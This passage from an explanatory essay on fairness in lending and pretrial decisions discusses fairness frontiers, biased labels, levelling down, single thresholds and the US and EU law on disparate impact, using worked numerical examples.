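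The new method came close to satisfying several fairness criteria at once, with about four points of extra error. It reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.17 to 0.05 and kept the gap in precision at 0.05, whereas META and LPP at least doubled the gap in precision. The method seems much worse if we look only at error and the equal opportunity difference, which don't measure these two gaps.

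## What a frontier can justify

A lender wants few errors and a small gap between groups, so it has no reason to choose a classifier off the frontier, because some classifier on it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The frontier's slope shows how much error each further reduction in the gap would add, and the lender or its regulator decides how much added error to accept.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, that total error measures what matters about the mistakes, and that the gap measures the harm to the worse-treated group. No theorem about frontiers can prove these assumptions.

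### When the records are wrong

Suppose the records list a random third of group 1's repayers as defaulters. An applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.6 then appears to have a probability of 0.4, so a model trained on the records refuses someone it should accept. Yet the records still give the correct true positive rate for the group. In the worked example, the lender accepted 210 of group 1's 390 repayers, or 54%. The faulty records would show only 260 repayers, but because these are a random selection, they would include on average 140 of the 210 accepted, which is again 54%.

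An equal opportunity constraint can therefore make a model more accurate, as *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved. Suppose a majority has 1,800 people and a minority has 600. In each group, half the people have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance, so the most accurate rule accepts only the better half of each group. If the records wrongly show a third of the minority's repayers as not repaying, its better half appears to have a 47% chance, and a model trained for accuracy refuses the whole minority. Under equal opportunity, the model would then have to refuse the whole majority too, which would add hundreds of recorded mistakes. Its best remaining option is to accept the better half of each group.

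The next table compares this population with the worked example, where the groups' true base rates differ. In both, the records miss a third of the repayers in the disadvantaged group.

| Population | Constraint | Error according to the records | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | None | 30.8% | 35.0% |
| Equal base rates | Equal opportunity | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Worked example | None | 23.0% | 26.5% |
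| Worked example | Equal opportunity | 28.4% | 26.9% |

In the first population, fairness adds almost a point of error according to the records but actually reduces error by five points. In the second, it adds 5.4 points according to the records but actually adds only 0.4. A lender that trusted the recorded frontier might well decide that closing the gap would add too much error.

Blum and Stangl's proof assumes equal true base rates, a best classifier that is equally accurate in both groups, errors spread evenly over each group, and unlimited data. When wrong labels are the only fault, the constraint recovers the best classifier if

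(1 − r) × (1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e) × (1 − 2v) − e] > 0

Here r is the minority's share of the population, e is the best classifier's error rate, and v is the share of the minority's positive outcomes that are wrongly recorded as negative. The left side is positive when refusing everyone would produce more recorded mistakes than the best classifier does. If the minority is at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, the condition holds for any v below 1.

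The result also holds when positive records go missing at random, and equalized odds works there too. Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because mislabelled repayers count as defaulters and distort the false positive rate. In the first population, the best rule would appear to accept 40% of the minority's defaulters and 30% of the majority's. Blum and Stangl report that demographic parity fails under both kinds of fault. This seems too pessimistic for wrong labels alone, because wrong labels don't change acceptance rates, and in this population demographic parity would lead to the same best rule. Giving the minority's recorded positives more weight in training can repair either fault by itself, but it may fail when both occur.

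*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other populations and model types, provided the most accurate classifier is fair and robust to the bias. If the most accurate classifier isn't fair, the constraint leads the lender to choose a less accurate one, as in the worked example.

When training data contain too few people from one group, enforcing fairness can raise or lower the model's overall accuracy, depending on the mix of applicants the lender uses it on. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, analyse a rule that equalizes average loss between groups. Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and a fair one has 18% for both. By their formula, the fair model is more accurate overall only if the majority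 makes up less than 60% of applicants. For a broader family of fairness criteria, they show that enforcing fairness on biased data can reduce accuracy even when the best classifier for the real population is fair.

All of this depends on the label errors being random. Suppose a group has 100 repayers, 50 in towns and 50 in the countryside, and the lender accepts 40 of the town repayers and 20 of the rural ones. Its true positive rate for the group is 60%. If the records miss half of the rural repayers, they show 75 repayers, of whom the lender accepted 50, or 67%. If the other group's rate is also 67%, the lender would appear to satisfy equal opportunity despite a real gap of seven points.

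Errors in the opposite direction do damage even when they are random. For a defendant, the positive outcome is committing no new offence, but the records show only arrests. Someone who reoffends without being caught is recorded as a positive outcome, so the measured rate includes people who didn't deserve release. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. They see no easy solution. One partial remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, where researchers believe this bias is smaller. Equal opportunity can't be used to check the records, since a lender or court measures it with the same faulty records.

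### When fairness methods reorder people

Random mislabelling lowers the apparent probability of everyone in a group by the same proportion. Their order stays the same, so a lower threshold can undo the effect. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) gives an example in which men and women with equal education deserve equal chances of a high income, but women's scores are 10% too low. To reach a shared threshold of 0.5, a woman needs a true probability of 0.56. A threshold of 0.45 for women restores equal treatment.

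They prove that group thresholds suffice in this way exactly when the biased score ranks the members of each group correctly. Reordering people within a group makes sense only if the bias has changed their order, as it would if the repayers missing from the records were mainly rural.

Goethals and colleagues compared the rankings that several popular fairness methods produce and found that some considerably reorder people within a group. A woman the original model would have accepted may lose a loan to another woman it scored lower, and the lender may be unable to give either of them a reason. The usual charts of error and disparity don't show this because they contain only group totals.

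Those charts also don't show how many people each method accepts. On Adult Income, where 23.9% of people have high incomes, one method accepted 0.5% of people and another accepted 39.3%. Comparing the accuracy of two such classifiers doesn't separate the effect of which people they accept from the effect of how many.

### What total error leaves out

Total error treats refusing a repayer and accepting a defaulter as equally bad. Treating errors equally is plainly wrong in medicine. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that if fewer than 1% of people have a certain cancer, a model that never predicts it is more than 99% accurate. The harm from each kind of error also depends on how a model is used. If police use facial recognition to search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. A missed match may lead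 to deportation if officials use the technology to check that someone is complying with visa conditions.

The best reply is to replace error with a weighted cost, which the earlier threshold formulas already allow, but somebody has to choose the weights. A lender's accounts record the loss from a default but not the harm to an applicant who is refused, so a frontier based on those accounts describes a trade-off for the lender rather than for everyone affected.

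Many decisions also allocate a fixed number of places. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, argue that researchers should hold the number of acceptances constant when calculating the cost of fairness. They find that this cost is usually highest when the number of places is close to the number of people an unconstrained classifier would accept, and low when there are places for very few people or nearly everyone.

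In the worked example, a lender with money for only 200 loans could lend solely to applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, about 120 in group 0 and 80 in group 1. This satisfies equal opportunity without adding any expected errors. With money for 900 loans, the number the lender makes without a constraint, equal opportunity raises error from 24.5% to 26.5%. If the lender can choose how many loans to make, error rises only to 26.1%.

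### Levelling down

The gap is an imperfect measure of harm because it shrinks just as much when one group's true positive rate falls as when the other's rises by the same amount. In the worked example, the lender closes most of the gap by accepting more people in group 1 and the rest by accepting fewer in group 0, whose true positive rate falls from 0.83 to 0.77. It could instead keep group 0's rate at 0.83 and close the rest of the gap by accepting about 76 more people in group 1, each with a 30% chance of repaying.

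| How the lender treats the last of the gap | Repayers accepted, group 0 | Repayers accepted, group 1 | Defaulters accepted, both groups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it open | 480 of 580 | 300 of 390 | 320 | 25.5% |
| Refuses more of group 0 | 446 | 300 | 297 | 26.1% |
| Accepts more of group 1 | 480 | 323 | 373 | 27.0% |

The last two rules both have a gap of zero. The frontier contains only the one with less error, so a lender that chooses from the frontier will never consider the other, even though 57 more repayers would get a loan under that rule.

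Mittelstadt and colleagues object to making one group worse off when nobody in the other gains from it, which they consider a general fault of fair machine learning. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult Income with deeper decision trees than the original and an equal opportunity constraint. Women's true positive rate rose and men's fell. Reporting only the difference between the two rates would not show that men's rate fell.

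In cancer screening, lowering the true positive rate for white patients means missing more of their cancers without helping Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

They propose replacing equality with a minimum:

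minimize error, subject to true positive rate ≥ h in every group

Lowering any group's rate no longer helps meet the requirement. In the worked example, the lender would choose the first row of the table with h at 0.77 and the third with h at 0.83. In their demonstrations on Adult Income, minimum rates removed the gaps in acceptance rates and in true negative rates without levelling down, but usually with a greater loss of accuracy. They drew these curves on the training data, so the loss could differ for new people.

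*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related proposal that keeps equality as the aim but gives each group a baseline below which it may not fall. *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to accuracy. In its synthetic example, both groups get 60% accuracy under strict equality, while another classifier achieves 71% for one group and 63% for the other.

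One good reply is that places are often limited. Two of the three critics, Mittelstadt and Russell, helped to make it. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the number of acceptances is fixed and the lender does as much as it can for the worst-off group, the groups end up equal. With 900 loans, group 0's true positive rate would fall to 0.69, but every loan it lost would go to someone in group 1. But a lender that left money unlent to equalize the rates would still be levelling down.

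Another reply, from *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), is that a group criterion can serve as a check for structural injustice without being a complete theory of who should get what. The paper also warns that enforcing a minimum standard between groups could still reduce the share of people in every group who have enough.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where an advantage was never justified, as with lavish funding for men's college sports. They also accept it as a protest, such as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while same-sex couples could not marry. They doubt that these reasons often apply to a classifier whose developer only asked for equal numbers across groups.

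The critique is stronger for screening than for lending, where a false positive is expensive and may also hurt the borrower. Accepting more of group 1 leads to 76 more defaults than refusing more of group 0, but it also gives loans to 57 more people who would repay them. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the people involved. A chart can at least show each group's true positive rate next to the gap, so that readers can see when the gap was narrowed by lowering one group's rate.

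### One threshold for everyone

Even without levelling down, the lender treats applicants with the same risk differently depending on their group. At zero disparity in the worked example, it refuses 56 people in group 0 who have a 60% chance of repaying, while accepting everyone in group 1 who has a 45% chance.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, object to such rules in decisions about whom to detain before trial. They define the benefit of detaining someone as

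probability of a violent crime − c

where c is the social and economic cost of a detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The total benefit is greatest when a court detains everyone whose probability exceeds c, whatever their race. This also holds every defendant to the same standard. Equal false positive rates would instead require separate thresholds, so that a court might detain white defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants only above 20%. Because release is the favourable decision here, equal false positive rates amount to equal opportunity. In the records from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that this kind of constraint could considerably reduce public safety, and that maximizing safety alone could produce stark racial disparities.

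Corbett-Davies and Goel's second point is that a gap in error rates need not be evidence of discrimination. The lender in the worked example still has a gap of 29 points with perfectly accurate probabilities and a threshold of one half for everybody, because 400 people in group 0 have a 90% chance of repaying and only 100 in group 1 do. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed far from the threshold, while discrimination would show in how a lender treats people close to it. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) cites a counterexample by Beigang in which unequal error rates would make a trial system count as biased against Muslims in one scenario and against Christians in another.

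So a gap doesn't prove that a lender discriminates, as Hardt and colleagues conceded with their two scenarios. Using a single threshold doesn't prove that the lender treats people fairly either, because fairness then depends on how the score is made. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give the example of redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.

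The worked example shows how this would escape notice. Suppose the lender stops collecting the information that separates group 1's 0.6 band from its 0.3 band and gives all 400 people in the two bands the average score of 0.45. The scores remain calibrated and the threshold stays at one half for everyone, but the group's true positive rate drops from 54% to 23%. A comparison of true positive rates would reveal the change.

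An applicant who would repay has an 83% chance of getting a loan in group 0 and a 54% chance in group 1. Treating equal scores equally does little for those in group 1 whose scores wrongly suggest they would default. Equal opportunity shifts part of the burden of such errors to the lender, who can improve the score.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards for different groups may be right where the wider effects are large, for example to improve the long-run distribution of wealth through lending. But they argue that a lender with such an aim should choose its thresholds by estimating those effects, not by equalizing error rates. Few lenders could make such estimates, but the argument is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a zero gap in error rates as the natural goal.

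### What the law allows

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (harming a group through a neutral rule without adequate justification). The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where an employer's high-school diploma requirement kept Black workers from promotion and had little to do with the job.

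A disparate impact case has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less disparity. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative.

A frontier is relevant to the third step. Suppose a lender's model has an error rate of 25.5% and a gap of 20 points. The frontier in the worked example has a gap of six points at the same error rate, so a better rule exists in principle. Wilms and Heitz propose using the frontier as a benchmark for this step. A court with a good estimate of each group's probabilities would not have to compare thousands of candidate models.

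A frontier is more useful for ruling out alternatives than for proving that one is available. If a lender's model is already on the true frontier, no rule that uses the same features can reduce the gap without increasing error. If the model lies above the frontier, the better rule may depend on group-specific thresholds that the lender may not be allowed to use. An estimated frontier may also be higher than the true one. Disparate impact cases usually compare acceptance rates, so a frontier for equal opportunity may not measure the disparity the court is considering.

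Explicit group thresholds may count as disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race or sex, and fair-lending law bars credit models from using either attribute. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had refused to promote white firefighters for fear of a disparate impact claim. Government bodies face strict constitutional limits on the use of race, which the Court tightened in 2023 when it rejected race-conscious university admissions. Training methods that use a protected attribute only to fit the model are legally safer than separate cut-offs, though a court might still object to their purpose.

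Federal policy has turned against disparate impact. President Trump told agencies to stop enforcing it in Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule removing it from the department's civil rights regulations, without the usual period for public comment. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional.

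None of these steps repeals a statute or overturns a Supreme Court decision. Employees can still bring disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, and borrowers can bring them over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Court confirmed in 2015. An American lender faces less legal risk from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but private lawsuits remain possible.

European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A frontier could be evidence about necessity, since a rule is hard to call necessary when another achieves the same aim with a smaller disadvantage. Separate thresholds by ethnicity or sex could be direct discrimination, which EU law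 permits only within narrow exceptions such as positive action. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the data behind credit-scoring systems to be examined for bias, but it does not set a permitted gap between groups.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy because they focus on equal treatment. EU law aims more at improving the position of disadvantaged groups, so a lender that closed its gap by refusing good borrowers might find that harder to defend in the EU.
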